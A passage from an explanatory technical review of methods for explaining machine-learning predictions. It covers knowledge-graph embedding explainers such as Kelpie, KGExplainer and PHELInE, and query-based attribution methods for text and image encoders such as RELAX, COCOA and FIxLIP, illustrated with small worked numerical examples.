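| Both (the unchanged copy) | (1, 2) | 4 | 3.5 | France |
| Spanish fact only | (0, 2) | 2 | 3 | Spain |
| Lyon fact only | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.5 | France |

Removing the Lyon fact flips the prediction, so under this training rule that fact is a necessary explanation by itself. Removing the Spanish fact increases France's lead from 0.5 to 1.5, so that fact was evidence for Spain.

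### From ranks to relevance

Kelpie sums up the comparison in one number:

necessary relevance of X = rank of t for the altered copy − rank of t for the unchanged copy

The Lyon fact has a relevance of 2 − 1 = 1, and the Spanish fact has a relevance of 0. Rossi and colleagues write that relevance never falls below 0, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. If the unchanged copy ranked France second, leaving out the Spanish fact could move France up to first, which would give that fact a relevance of −1.

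By definition, a necessary explanation only has to move t out of first place. Rossi and colleagues set a higher threshold of 5 places, which they found to be a good compromise between strong explanations and short computing times. The higher threshold makes Kelpie less likely to cite a fact because of a small random change in rank, but Kelpie may also return three facts where one would have been enough to change the answer.

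For a sufficient explanation, Kelpie draws ten random entities for which the model does not rank t first. It post-trains two copies of each, one unchanged and one with the facts in X added, and calculates

(rank of t before − rank of t after) / (rank of t before − 1)

The denominator is the largest possible gain, so a result of 1 means t reached first place. Kelpie averages the ten results and accepts X if the average is above 0.9.

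Suppose one of these entities is Ben, whose only fact is that he speaks Spanish. His vector is (0, 2), and the model predicts Spain. If we add the fact that he was born in Lyon, his vector becomes (1, 2) and France moves from second place to first, so the result is 1. Another entity, Cleo, speaks a language whose vector is (1, 0.5). She needs b = 4 for that fact to score 2, so her vector is (0, 4), and Spain beats France by 6 to 4. Adding the Lyon fact changes her vector to (1, 4), but Spain still wins by 6.5 to 6, so the result is 0. Whether the Lyon fact counts as sufficient therefore depends on how many entities like Ben and how many like Cleo Kelpie draws.

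The average can also pass the threshold even if no entity's top answer changes. If t moves from rank 1,001 to rank 51 for all ten entities, the relevance is 950/1,000 = 0.95, although the model still ranks fifty other answers above t for each entity.

### Choosing which facts to test

Some entities appear in hundreds or thousands of training facts, so Kelpie first selects the 20 facts closest to the predicted answer t. For each fact that links h to an entity q, it measures the shortest path from q to t, ignoring the direction of the links and leaving out the predicted fact itself. In the Obama example, (Barack Obama, president_of, USA) has distance 0 because q is the USA. His birth in Honolulu has distance 1. The fact that Bill Gates supported him has distance 2, since Gates was born in Seattle and Seattle is in the USA.

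This filter favours facts that a person would consider relevant, which is a drawback in an explainer meant to expose spurious correlations. The fact that Obama is left-handed would have a distance of at least 2, through some other left-handed American. If 20 other facts were closer, Kelpie would discard it before testing whether the model relied on it. Rossi and colleagues also tried choosing facts by how similar q's type is to t's and got similar results, but that filter has the same bias.

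From 20 facts, Kelpie could build 6,195 different sets of one to four. It searches them in order of size:

1. Post-train without each single fact and record its relevance.
2. For each pair, average the relevances of its two facts. Test the pairs by post-training, starting with the highest average.
3. Stop and return the first set that passes the threshold.
4. After a failure, divide the relevance of the current set by the best relevance found so far at this size. Call the result ρ, and move on to larger sets with probability 1 − ρ.
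5. Do the same for sets of three and then four. If no set passes, return the one with the highest relevance.

Rossi and colleagues use the average relevance of the last ten sets in step 4, which makes the rule less sensitive to one odd result. If the best pair so far has a relevance of 4 and the last ten average 1, then ρ is 0.25 and Kelpie has a 75% chance of stopping its search of pairs. Because this choice is random, two runs on the same model can return different explanations.

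The search order rests on the assumption that strong sets consist of facts that are also strong individually. Rossi and colleagues found this to be true in general, though the set with the highest average wasn't always the best. Kelpie can miss redundant evidence. If either of two facts can keep an answer in first place, each has a relevance of 0 alone, so Kelpie puts the pair at the end of the queue and may stop searching pairs before reaching it. It still succeeded on the Penarth prediction, where it cited all three facts about the town's location, and the prediction failed after retraining without them.

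Kelpie's limit of four facts per explanation also seems to matter. Rossi and colleagues chose it because longer explanations hardly ever added anything, but the necessary explanations for ComplEx on FB15k-237 averaged 3.83 facts. Kelpie must therefore have reached sets of four for most of these predictions, and some of those sets may be the best it found even though they never passed the threshold.

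Rossi and colleagues also report that necessary explanations are always longer than sufficient ones for the same model and dataset, but their own figures include exceptions. On FB15k-237, sufficient explanations averaged 3.43 facts for TransE and 3.09 for ConvE, while necessary ones averaged 2.50 and 2.26. It would make sense for necessary explanations to be longer, because they have to remove all the redundant evidence, while one strong fact may be enough to produce an answer.

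### Why not use SHAP?

SHAP rates each input by its Shapley value, which is the average effect of adding that input to every possible combination of the others. Kelpie could in principle do the same with facts, measuring the effect of each combination by post-training. But 20 facts have more than a million combinations. KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model, estimates Shapley values from a sample of the combinations. When Rossi and colleagues tried it in place of Kelpie's search, it still needed hundreds of thousands of post-trainings per prediction, compared with dozens or hundreds for Kelpie. At one second each, 200,000 post-trainings would take more than two days.

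Most Shapley methods also assume that the inputs are independent, but facts about one person rarely are. For example, someone born in Lyon is more likely than average to speak French.

Kelpie generally took seconds or minutes per explanation on a server with four GPUs. Sufficient explanations tended to take longer because Kelpie has to try each candidate set on ten entities. The initial cut to 20 facts saves a lot of time. For ComplEx on FB15k-237, Rossi and colleagues found that extraction time stayed nearly level for heads with up to 350 facts when Kelpie made this cut, but rose almost exponentially with the number of facts about the head when it didn't.

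### What freezing leaves out

If developers retrained the whole model without the Lyon fact, the vectors for Ana, Lyon and born_in would all change, and these changes would affect the vectors of other people and places. Post-training keeps every vector except Ana's as the original training left it.

The frozen vectors also still carry traces of the removed fact. The original training adjusted the vector for Spanish partly to fit Ana's vector, which the Lyon fact had helped to determine. Kelpie then trains the altered copy against that same Spanish vector. This hardly matters for an entity with thousands of facts, because one person has little effect on its vector. It could matter for a village that appears in only two or three facts, or for a rare relation.

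Kelpie also selects only from facts that mention the head (or the tail, when it explains why the model predicted a particular head). Ana's birthplace presumably bears on her citizenship because Lyon is in France, but Kelpie can't include (Lyon, located_in, France) in its explanation, so the reader has to infer that link and may infer the wrong one.

Kelpie's explanations can leave a lot to interpretation. In one of Rossi and colleagues' examples, Kelpie explained the prediction that Billy Halop acted in *Hell's Kitchen* by three other films in which he appeared. Halop belonged to an acting group called the Dead End Kids, which isn't in the graph, and Rossi and colleagues infer that the model had learned that the same actors worked together. That is a reasonable guess, but the explanation lists only Halop's films. Any information about his fellow actors would have to come from the films' frozen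 vectors, which Kelpie doesn't explain.

Despite these limits, Kelpie can find spurious correlations. In YAGO3-10, it explained many correct predictions of people's birthplaces by the football clubs they played for. For example, it explained Otto Hemele's birth in Prague by his affiliation with Slavia Prague. Rossi, Firmani and colleagues found in *Explaining Link Prediction with Kelpie* that footballers in the dataset were born in their club's city unnaturally often. The dataset also contains few personal facts, so the models had little else to base their predictions on. Adding the club facts to other people changed their predicted birthplaces, which is better evidence that the models relied on this pattern than its presence in the graph alone.

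### Guessing the recipe

An outsider who knows the training facts but not how the model was trained can still run post-training, but has to guess the loss, the false triples, any penalty on large coordinates, the learning rate, the number of passes and the random starting vectors. Rossi and colleagues used a different loss for each of the three models they tested. TransE's loss compared true and false triples in pairs, ComplEx's treated each prediction as a choice among all entities, and ConvE's classified each triple separately as true or false.

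The unchanged copy gives the outsider a partial check on the guessed recipe. If a copy of Ana with all her facts doesn't behave like the original, something in the recipe is probably wrong, but a good match doesn't show that the recipe is right. The rule in the Ana example chose the smallest vector that fits her facts, as a penalty would. Suppose the real recipe had no penalty and used no false triples. With both facts in place, the scores alone fix her vector at (1, 2), so the two recipes produce identical unchanged copies. Without the Lyon fact, nothing in the real recipe moves her first coordinate, because the Spanish fact doesn't depend on it. The coordinate stays at its random starting value, and France keeps first place whenever that value is above 2/3. The Lyon fact is therefore always necessary under the guessed recipe, but only for some starting values under the real one.

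The penalty also brings back the rescaling problem. Suppose Ana had a single fact whose score was a + b. The smallest vector that gives it a score of 2 is (1, 1), and with that vector France beats Spain by 3 to 2. If we multiply the first coordinate of every entity by 4 and adjust the relations to keep every score the same, post-training gives Ana a vector that corresponds to about (0.12, 1.88) in the original coordinates, and Spain wins by 2.88 to 2.12. A developer who works with the model exactly as trained doesn't face this problem, but an outsider may not know whether someone rescaled the vectors before sharing them.

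Good predictions are little help in working out which settings were used to train a model. When Lonardi and colleagues trained ComplEx on FB15k-237 with the settings published for Kelpie, the ranks were good, but the loss on held-out facts rose during training. MRR and Hits@k did not reflect this rise because they depend only on the order of the scores. Lonardi and colleagues chose new settings for their own experiments.

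### Why the test of sufficiency is a proxy

Kelpie's transfer test keeps the rest of the graph in the training data, so "sufficient" means sufficient in combination with the rest of the graph rather than literally sufficient alone.

Lonardi and colleagues' chain of three facts from Paris to Europe illustrates the difference. To test the first link, from Paris to Île-de-France, we could add the false fact that Los Angeles is in Île-de-France and see whether the model now places Los Angeles in Europe. If it does, the first link counts as a sufficient explanation. But that link is sufficient only because the other two are still in the training data. A model trained on the first link alone would have no information connecting Île-de-France to Europe.

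The transfer test therefore shows that a fact is enough given everything else in the graph, which can be useful to know. In another case, Kelpie explained the prediction that the actor Utpal Dutt was Indian by citing the facts that he had lived in Kolkata, was Hindu, and was of Indian and Bengali ethnicity. Giving these facts to other people made the model predict that they were Indian too. The gradient-shift method and CRIAGE instead chose the fact that Dutt was married, which did not transfer. But Lonardi and colleagues point out that a user may want to know whether a prediction would hold if the model learned from one fact alone, and the transfer test leaves that uncertain.

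Transfer also depends on what else the graph contains about the other entities. Los Angeles would still have its true link to Southern California, which pulls its vector away from Europe. The Lyon fact failed to change Cleo's predicted citizenship for the same reason, even though it is enough to change the prediction for a copy of Ana with no other facts. Using more than ten entities would make the average more stable, but it would still measure whether the facts can outweigh the existing evidence about other people.

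### Grouping facts and adding new ones

Several later explainers keep Kelpie's basic approach but change which facts it considers. Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi, in *Explanation of Link Predictions on Knowledge Graphs*, group similar facts before the search. In their example, the explainer can treat the actor Keanu Reeves's roles in *The Matrix*, its two sequels and *Johnny Mnemonic* as one summary fact, "Keanu Reeves acted in cyberpunk films", instead of testing each role separately. Post-training then removes all four original facts at once. Grouping 20 facts into eight summary facts reduces the number of possible sets of up to four from 6,195 to 162.

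The coarsest summary groups all entities of the same class together. Two finer versions split a group if its members have different links in the graph, for example if two films have different distributors. This reduces the risk of missing a single important film, but leaves more groups to test. When searching for necessary explanations for 100 predictions by ComplEx on YAGO4-20, plain Kelpie tested 3,882 sets, while Kelpie with the coarsest summary tested 1,515.

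Barile and colleagues also changed the initial filter. Each link in a path now counts as shorter if it joins entities that belong to similar classes. They measure similarity by dividing the number of classes two entities share by the number that either belongs to. If Honolulu is a place and a city, and the USA is a place and a country, they share one class out of three, so the similarity is 1/3 and the link has a length of 2/3. The change had almost no effect on the number of sets tested, and it strengthens the bias towards sensible-looking facts, since a spurious clue such as left-handedness has little in common with a country. In many cases, though, the filter had nothing to remove. Of the 100 TransE predictions that they explained on DB50K, a small sample of the public graph DBpedia, 98 had heads with fewer than 20 facts.

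In most of Barile and colleagues' retraining tests, at least one version of the summary beat plain Kelpie, but with several versions to choose from, one may come out ahead by chance. Testing a summary can also mean removing many more facts. Kelpie's explanation for why ComplEx predicted that the actor Gabourey Sidibe is American consisted of three facts, about two films and a television series. The coarsest summary had only two facts, one about films and one about television, but these stood for seven original facts. Removing seven facts will often do more damage than removing three, even if they are no better chosen. Barile and colleagues argue that the longer explanation takes little extra effort to read, which may be true, but it doesn't meet the definition of a smallest set.

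Other explanations add facts that the graph lacks. Lonardi and colleagues describe another method by Barile and colleagues that uses graph summaries to find such facts. *From Explanations to Interventions* (2026) describes Imagine, which generates plausible triples that change a prediction's rank. In an example from Lonardi and colleagues, a graph of countries doesn't record that France borders Germany and Italy. Adding these two facts and retraining could raise the score of (France, located_in, Europe) and could lower the score of a wrong prediction that France is in Asia.

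Added facts can show what information the model is missing, which may be especially helpful when a prediction is wrong. But like the missing links in LinkLogic's output, they can't be a necessary explanation.

### Retraining a neighbourhood

KGExplainer retrains more of the model than Kelpie does. Ma, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *KGExplainer* that a list of separate facts often fails to explain a prediction, so their method returns a connected piece of the graph. In their example, a model predicts that the online retailers Alibaba and JD.com are competitors. The fact that both invest in retail isn't convincing by itself, because they might operate in different countries. Adding the fact that both are in China makes the explanation more persuasive.

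The method first collects the entities that lie within a few links of both the head and the tail. Starting from the head, it removes each neighbouring entity and its links in turn, and retrains the vectors in this part of the graph. It keeps the entities whose removal changes the prediction's score the most, then repeats the process with their neighbours until it reaches the tail. During retraining, the relation vectors and a ring of surrounding entities stay frozen so that the new vectors remain comparable with the rest of the model. In Ana's case, this would let the vectors of Lyon and France change when the graph does, which Kelpie doesn't allow.

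Redundancy is again a problem, because Ma and colleagues want a small subgraph that is enough to preserve the prediction, but they build it from the entities whose removal does the most harm. If Ana has links to both Lyon and Paris, and either one is enough to make her French, removing one may barely change the score. The search may then leave out both cities and include an entity that matters less. The requirement that explanations be connected also concerns plausibility. A model may well rely on a fact that has no short connection to its answer, and KGExplainer could not include that fact.

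Ma and colleagues use distillation to check whether a subgraph is enough to produce the prediction. They train a second model to reproduce the embedding model's outputs. The second model is a graph neural network, which computes its predictions from the links around an entity. Unlike a finished embedding model, it can score a prediction using only the subgraph it receives. If it still gives the right answer, the subgraph is enough for the graph neural network, but the embedding model may have used other evidence. Lonardi and colleagues raise a related concern that frozen vectors were learned from the whole graph, so an explanation that relies on them isn't independent of the facts it leaves out.

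KGEx also returns sets of facts. According to Barile and colleagues, it combines samples of the graph with surrogate models trained by distillation. A surrogate trained this way learns partly from the finished model's scores, which already reflect facts outside the sample, so it may still predict France for Ana even if its sample contains no evidence for that answer.

### Pseudo-retraining

The explainer in *Hakken*, called PHELInE, retrains no part of the original model. It replaces retraining with a surrogate that the developers train only once:

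1. Query the original model for the scores of many true and false triples.
2. Train a graph neural network called GraphSAGE to reproduce those scores, with the intact training graph as its input. GraphSAGE works out an entity's vector from its neighbours, so it can give new scores for an altered graph without further training.
3. Find paths in the graph that connect the head and tail of the prediction.
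4. For each path, run GraphSAGE on the graph without the path, and on a graph that contains nothing but the path.
5. Return the most influential paths, with preference for those that pass through different entities.

The two measures of influence are

necessity = original model's score − surrogate's score without the path

sufficiency = surrogate's score with only the path − original model's score

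*Hakken* calls this procedure "pseudo-retraining" and says it needs only query access to the original model's score function. But an outsider also needs the training facts, because the surrogate takes the training graph as input. In an alternative version, PHELInE looks for paths by picking random links and keeping those the original model scores highly, whether or not the graph contains them. The surrogate still needs the training graph to measure their influence.

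A more serious problem is that the surrogate is trained only to match scores on the intact graph, not to reproduce how the original model responds to a change in its training data. Suppose one surrogate reproduces France's score for Ana from her link to Lyon, and another from her link to Spanish. Both could match the original model perfectly on the intact graph but lead to different conclusions about which link is necessary. Training on many triples will rule out some bad surrogates, but it will still be hard to separate two kinds of evidence that usually occur together. The paper acknowledges that the explanations depend on how well the surrogate approximates the original model on altered graphs.

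The necessity formula also mixes the effect of removing a path with the surrogate's ordinary errors. Suppose the original model gives a prediction a score of 0.90 and the surrogate gives it 0.80 on the intact graph. If the surrogate's score falls to 0.75 without some path, PHELInE reports a necessity of 0.15, although removing the path lowered the score by only 0.05. The extra 0.10 is the same for every candidate path for this prediction, so it doesn't affect their order, but it overstates each path's importance and distorts comparisons between predictions. Starting from the surrogate's score on the intact graph and subtracting its score without the path would solve this, much as Kelpie compares an altered copy with an unchanged one.

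The original model in *Hakken* combines a graph network with a language model that processes sentences about each entity from scientific papers. PHELInE's surrogate uses only the graph, so if a sentence about a gene was the main reason for a prediction, PHELInE would still explain the prediction by a path in the graph.

The advantage of this approach is speed. PHELInE can produce explanations in seconds, even for graphs as large as the biomedical one in *Hakken*, which has more than 7 million facts. Laboratory experiments confirmed two of the system's predictions, interactions between the genes TP53 and BAMBI and between RAF1 and TNF. These results support the prediction model, but a correct prediction can come with a wrong explanation. To test the surrogate, developers could remove a sample of paths, retrain the original model each time, and compare the real changes in score with the estimated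 ones. An outsider without the training recipe couldn't run that test.

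## How are text and image encoders explained through an interface?

A knowledge graph embedding model stores each entity's vector in a table, so changing that vector requires training again on different facts. A text or image encoder instead computes a vector from whatever input it receives. Anyone with access to its interface can therefore change the input and compare the two vectors, for example by deleting a word from a sentence and sending it again.

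Companies that sell access to an encoder rarely publish its training data, and outsiders can't retrain it. Explanations of encoders therefore cite words or image regions instead of training facts. They can show that a vector depends on the word "cheap", but not which training texts caused this. Outsiders can do little more than send queries, though many interfaces return whole vectors as well as scores.

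### Turning a vector into a number

Most explainers rate parts of an input by their effect on a single number, but an encoder returns hundreds of coordinates, which are as unreadable as those of a knowledge graph model. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, instead measure how well an altered input's vector matches the original one. If f(x) is the vector of the original input x, they explain the function

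g(x′) = f(x) · f(x′)

where x′ is any altered version of x. Suppose f(x) = (3, 4), so that g(x) = 25. If hiding part of an image changes the vector to (3, 1), g falls to 13. Rotating all the vectors in the model would change neither number, so this method avoids the problem that makes coordinate heatmaps of TransE meaningless. Any existing explainer can then rate the pixels by their effect on g. If its ratings normally add up to the model's output minus a baseline, and it is linear in the function it explains, the new ratings add up to the squared length of f(x) minus a baseline.

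An inner product also grows with the length of a vector. An altered input with the vector (6, 8) would score 50, twice as much as the original scores with itself. Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021), in *RELAX*, use cosine similarity to avoid this. Their method has three steps:

1. Draw a random 7 × 7 grid of zeros and ones, enlarge it smoothly to the size of the image, and multiply the pixels by it. This darkens some regions and leaves others visible.
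2. Encode the masked image and compute the cosine similarity s between its vector and the original one.
3. Repeat with 3,000 masks. Rate each pixel by the average of s × m, where m is the mask's value at that pixel, from 0 (hidden) to 1 (visible).

For example, suppose a photo shows a bird against the sky, and masks hide each region half the time. The similarity is 1 when the bird is visible and 0.4 when it is hidden, regardless of the sky. The bird's rating is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the sky's is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The sky has no effect on the similarity but still gets a rating well above zero, so only the differences between ratings are meaningful.

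Wickstrøm and colleagues mostly tested whether RELAX's ratings pick out the objects in a photo. For an encoder trained with labels, RELAX's highest-rated pixel fell on a labelled object in 72.6% of photos from one dataset, compared with 67.1% for the best gradient-based alternative. When 13 people each chose their favourite explanation for ten images, RELAX and a variant that drops uncertain pixels together received 108 of the 130 votes. Both tests measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. If an encoder recognised boats by the water around them, a faithful explanation would highlight the water and do badly on both. Wickstrøm and colleagues also reported a faithfulness score, but they computed it with AlexNet, a separate image classifier, so it is weak evidence about the encoders they were explaining.

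### Similar to what?

Users often want to know why an image resembles some other group of images, which neither method can answer because both compare the image only with itself. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, propose COCOA, which explains this number:

average similarity to the corpus − average similarity to the foil

The corpus is a set of examples that the user chooses, such as photos of dogs, and the foil is a set to contrast them with, such as photos of cats or a random mixture. With CLIP, a pair of encoders trained to give a photo and its caption similar vectors, both sets can consist of captions. Suppose a photo of a dog has a similarity of 0.30 to "This is a photo of a dog" and 0.22 to the same sentence about a cat. Hiding the fur lowers these to 0.24 and 0.16, so the difference stays at 0.08. Hiding the snout lowers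 the dog similarity to 0.25 and leaves the cat similarity alone, so the difference falls to 0.03. The fur matters for looking like a dog, but only the snout matters for looking more like a dog than a cat. (Explaining France's lead over Spain, instead of France's score, makes the same kind of distinction.)

COCOA needs few extra queries. Each average is an inner product between the image's unit-length vector and a vector that stays the same for every mask, so the outsider encodes the corpus and foil only once. Lin and colleagues used 100 corpus images and 1,500 foil images, but found that even one corpus image could work well. The method can't help if the encoder has learned nothing about the chosen corpus.

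They also used COCOA to study SimCLR, an encoder trained without labels to give altered copies of the same photo similar vectors. In a photo of an English springer spaniel, COCOA highlighted the dog's face, including in flipped and cropped copies. When they rotated the photo by 90 degrees, a change SimCLR's training had not included, a classifier that used the vectors labeled the dog a llama, and COCOA highlighted its body instead.

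### Deletion and insertion tests

In a deletion test, the tester removes the highest-rated pixels or words first and records the model's output after each step. If the explanation is good, the output should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the curve. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred input and adds the highest-rated parts first, so a larger area indicates a better explanation.

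Lin and colleagues replaced deleted pixels with blurred ones. As the output, they used the probability that a classifier trained on the encoder's vectors gave to the corpus's class. These are their results for an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos, with random masks as the source of the ratings:

| Method | Same class: insertion | Same class: deletion | Different class: insertion | Different class: deletion |
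|---|---|---|---|---|
| RELAX | 0.630 | 0.283 | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| COCOA | 0.663 | 0.256 | 0.107 | 0.031 |
| Random ratings | 0.329 | 0.329 | 0.070 | 0.070 |

COCOA's advantage is small when the image belongs to the same class as the corpus. When it doesn't, RELAX does worse than random ratings, because it rates pixels by how much they keep the image's vector where it is, without using the corpus. If the image is a dog and the corpus is cats, the pixels it rates highly tend to count against the image being a cat, so the low score isn't really a failure of RELAX.

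An outsider seems to lose little by not having gradients in the same-class test, where COCOA with random masks had better insertion scores and slightly worse deletion scores than COCOA with either of two gradient-based methods. Crabbé and van der Schaar got a different result when they hid the highest-rated inputs and measured how far the vector moved. Every method beat random choices, but integrated gradients, which needs access to the network, moved the vector furthest in all three models.

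### When two words do the same job

Removing one word at a time is the simplest way to explain a text's similarity to another text, but it fails when words are redundant. Suppose someone searches for "budget accommodation" and the top result is "cheap, inexpensive rooms by the station". Removing either "cheap" or "inexpensive" lowers the similarity by only 0.02, because the other word remains. Removing both lowers it by 0.40. The two single removals add up to 0.04, so the explanation misses nine tenths of the joint effect. Redundant facts caused the same problem for methods for explaining knowledge graphs.

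Shapley values solve this by averaging each word's effect over every order in which the words could be added. Whichever synonym comes first adds 0.38, and the other adds 0.02. Each comes before the other in half of the orders, so each gets (0.38 + 0.02)/2 = 0.20, and together they account for the full 0.40. For longer texts, sampling the combinations is much more practical than it was for Kelpie, because each one needs a single query instead of a post-training run.

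A deletion test shows the difference. Suppose removing "rooms" lowers the similarity by 0.05 regardless of which other words are present. Single removals then rank "rooms" first, while Shapley values rank the two synonyms first. The table gives the similarity minus its value when all three words are missing. This difference is 0.45 before any words are deleted.

| Ranking | Left after deleting one, two, three words | Reached after inserting one, two, three words |
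|---|---|---|
| Single removals | 0.40, 0.38, 0 | 0.05, 0.43, 0.45 |
| Shapley values | 0.43, 0.05, 0 | 0.38, 0.40, 0.45 |

Insertion minus deletion, summed over the steps, is −0.30 for single removals and +0.30 for Shapley values. A random order would average zero, so single removals do worse than chance in this case.

### Which word matches which region?

Even correct ratings for every word and region can fail to show which word the model matches to which region. Suppose a picture of a banana beside a tractor has the caption "banana, tractor". Each encoder adds up one vector per word or region, and the score is the inner product of the two sums. The vectors are (1, 0) for the word "banana" and the banana region, and (0, 1) for the word "tractor" and the tractor region. The score is 2, and removing any one word or region lowers it to 1. If the vectors of the two words are swapped, "banana"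 matches the tractor region and "tractor" matches the banana region. The score is still 2, each removal still lowers it to 1, and the Shapley values don't change, so ratings of single words and regions can't distinguish the model with correct matches from the one with swapped matches.

Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, give the general reason: similarity multiplies features of one input by features of the other, so an explanation has to rate pairs. Write s for the similarity, a and b for the two inputs, and a∖i for a without its part i. The effect of the pair (i, j) is

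s(a, b) − s(a∖i, b) − s(a, b∖j) + s(a∖i, b∖j)

If s is an inner product of the returned vectors, this equals

(f(a) − f(a∖i)) · (f(b) − f(b∖j))

For the word "banana" and the banana region, both differences are (1, 0), so the pair's effect is 1. Exchanging the words' vectors makes it 0. An outsider who receives vectors can therefore rate all 120 pairs between a ten-word sentence and a twelve-word sentence with 24 queries, one for each full sentence and one for each version with a single word removed. The same formula applies to cosine similarity after scaling every vector to length 1. But this shortcut removes only one part from each input, so redundant words remain a problem.

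Some encoders return a separate vector for each word. Opitz and colleagues warn that matching these vectors isn't the same as matching the words themselves, because the encoder has already mixed information from the rest of the sentence into each vector.

FIxLIP, from Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, covers redundancy and matching together. It hides random sets of image patches and words, keeping each one visible with probability p, and records the similarity each time. It then fits this formula to the results by least squares:

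estimated similarity = constant + sum of eᵢ over the visible parts + sum of eᵢⱼ over the visible pairs

A pair can be a word and a patch, two words, or two patches. For the synonyms in the hotel example, the fit assigns 0.38 to each word and −0.36 to the pair. The pair's value is negative because the second word adds little to the first.

To give one number per word, FIxLIP adds the word's own effect to p times its pair effects. Each synonym then gets 0.38 − 0.36p. This is 0.20 at p = 0.5, the same as the Shapley value, and about 0.13 at p = 0.7. As p approaches 1, it falls to 0.02, which is the result of removing a single word. The importance of a redundant word therefore depends partly on p, a setting of the explainer.

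Fitting all these pairs takes a lot of data. With 196 patches and 30 words, there are 25,425 pairs, and Baniecki and colleagues keep only the most promising words and patches when inputs are that large. They also take advantage of CLIP encoding images and captions separately. For example, 1,000 encoded masked images and 1,000 encoded masked captions can be combined into a million scores. This requires an interface that returns vectors, since getting the same scores from one that returns only similarities would take a million queries.

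One test checked whether explanations match words to the right regions, using images that each combined photos of four different objects and captions that named one to four of them. The score is the share of the explanation's total weight that has the expected sign, which is positive between a word and its own object and negative between a word and the other objects. Random ratings score 0.25.

| Method | What it rates | Needs gradients? | One object named | Four objects named |
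|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | Single parts | Yes | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | Single parts | No | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| XCLIP | Word-patch pairs | Yes | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.7 | Single parts and all pairs | No | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The test assumes that CLIP matches the words correctly. If it didn't, even a faithful explanation would get a low score. Baniecki and colleagues also found higher scores for SigLIP-2, a newer model, and concluded that it "can be more faithfully explained". The higher scores could equally be due to SigLIP-2 being better at matching words to objects.

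The ranking of the methods also depends on the test. XCLIP had the highest scores for captions with two or more objects, but did poorly in deletion and insertion tests on 1,000 captioned photos, where FIxLIP did best. Baniecki and colleagues think XCLIP did poorly in those tests because it leaves out the effects of single parts and of pairs within the caption or the image. FIxLIP's results got worse as the number of patches grew.

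Pairs might show a user that a high similarity is right but for the wrong reason. In one of their examples, the strongest pair joined "doll" in a photo's caption to an image patch that contained the word "dollar".

### What access to the network adds

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, rate pairs of words with calculus instead of queries. A Siamese encoder uses the same network for both inputs. The method starts from a neutral reference r, a row of meaningless padding tokens, and moves in small steps towards the real text a. At each step it computes how every coordinate of the output changes with every number in the input. The average of these derivatives is a matrix J, called the integrated Jacobian. The contribution of input number i in text a and input number j in text b is

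Aᵢⱼ = (a − r)ᵢ × (JₐᵀJ_b)ᵢⱼ × (b − r)ⱼ

Summing the entries for each pair of words gives a table with one number per pair. In an example with coffee reviews, the table correctly linked "not … good" to "bad".

With enough steps, the numbers add up exactly to the similarity score, which masking doesn't guarantee. But this exact version applies only to a modified model. Möller and colleagues had to replace cosine similarity with an inner product, shift all the vectors so that the reference's vector became zero, and fine-tune the encoder. The best modified model agreed with human similarity ratings almost as well as the standard one (rank correlation 0.859 versus 0.876). Opitz and colleagues describe an approximate version for unmodified encoders, and *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024) extends pair ratings to any differentiable pair of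 encoders, such as CLIP. Every version needs derivatives, which an interface that returns only vectors doesn't provide.

An exact sum shows that nothing is missing from the total, but the choice of reference and path determines how the method divides it. In the hotel example, 0.20 + 0.20 and 0.38 + 0.02 both add up to 0.40, but the synonyms get equal shares only in the first. Möller and colleagues therefore go too far when they take the exact sum as proof that the explanation is faithful.

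In their results for 1,000 pairs of sentences, the top 5% of contributions added up to 77% of the score on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. They had to include at least 78% of all contributions to bring the standard deviation below 5 points. A list of the three most important word pairs may therefore give a poor idea of why two sentences scored as they did.

### Unnatural inputs

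All the query-based methods depend on how an encoder responds to damaged inputs. A photo with black patches or a sentence with random gaps is unlike most of what the encoder saw in training. A drop in similarity may mean that the hidden part mattered or that the encoder responds erratically to damage. Deleting words can also change the meaning of those that remain, as when "not good" becomes "good". Wickstrøm and colleagues recognise that masks shift the distribution of pixel values, but report that this didn't affect their explanations.

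Deletion and insertion tests can't rule the problem out, because they damage inputs much as the explainers do. For instance, FIxLIP fits its formula to the similarities of masked inputs, so it should do well in a test on masked inputs even if an encoder treats natural inputs differently.

The simplest remedy is to hide less, which FIxLIP can do by raising p, but that makes redundancy harder to detect. In the hotel example, 25% of the masks hide both synonyms at p = 0.5, 9% at p = 0.7, and only 1% at p = 0.9. At high p, the fit would therefore have to estimate the most important effect from very few inputs.

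The method of hiding a word matters too. Baniecki and colleagues make the text encoder ignore certain tokens (words or pieces of words), which an interface that accepts only plain text wouldn't allow. They name deleting words or replacing them with a placeholder as alternatives, but an outsider who does either is running a somewhat different experiment.

BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images, splits words into pieces, so "saddle embolus", a type of blood clot, becomes "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us". Hiding some of these pieces leaves text that no doctor would write. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (Rymarski, Rempała and colleagues, 2026) uses a grammar parser to group the pieces into phrases, and hides or shows each phrase as a whole. On captions of fewer than ten words, grouping raised the difference between insertion and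 deletion scores from 0.73 to 0.79, a small gain given that the scores had spreads of 0.34 and 0.41. On captions of more than 30 words, the ungrouped pieces did slightly better.

Rymarski and colleagues suggest that the ungrouped version scores well on long captions because it tracks the model's "scattered attention to background noise". If so, that version is more faithful, since the noise is part of what the model responds to. Grouping reduces more than 70 words and patches to fewer than 15 units, whose effects are easier to estimate from 50,000 masks. But it may hide a model's reliance on part of a phrase. If BiomedCLIP responded only to "embolus" and ignored "saddle", an explanation that treats "saddle embolus" as one unit couldn't show this.

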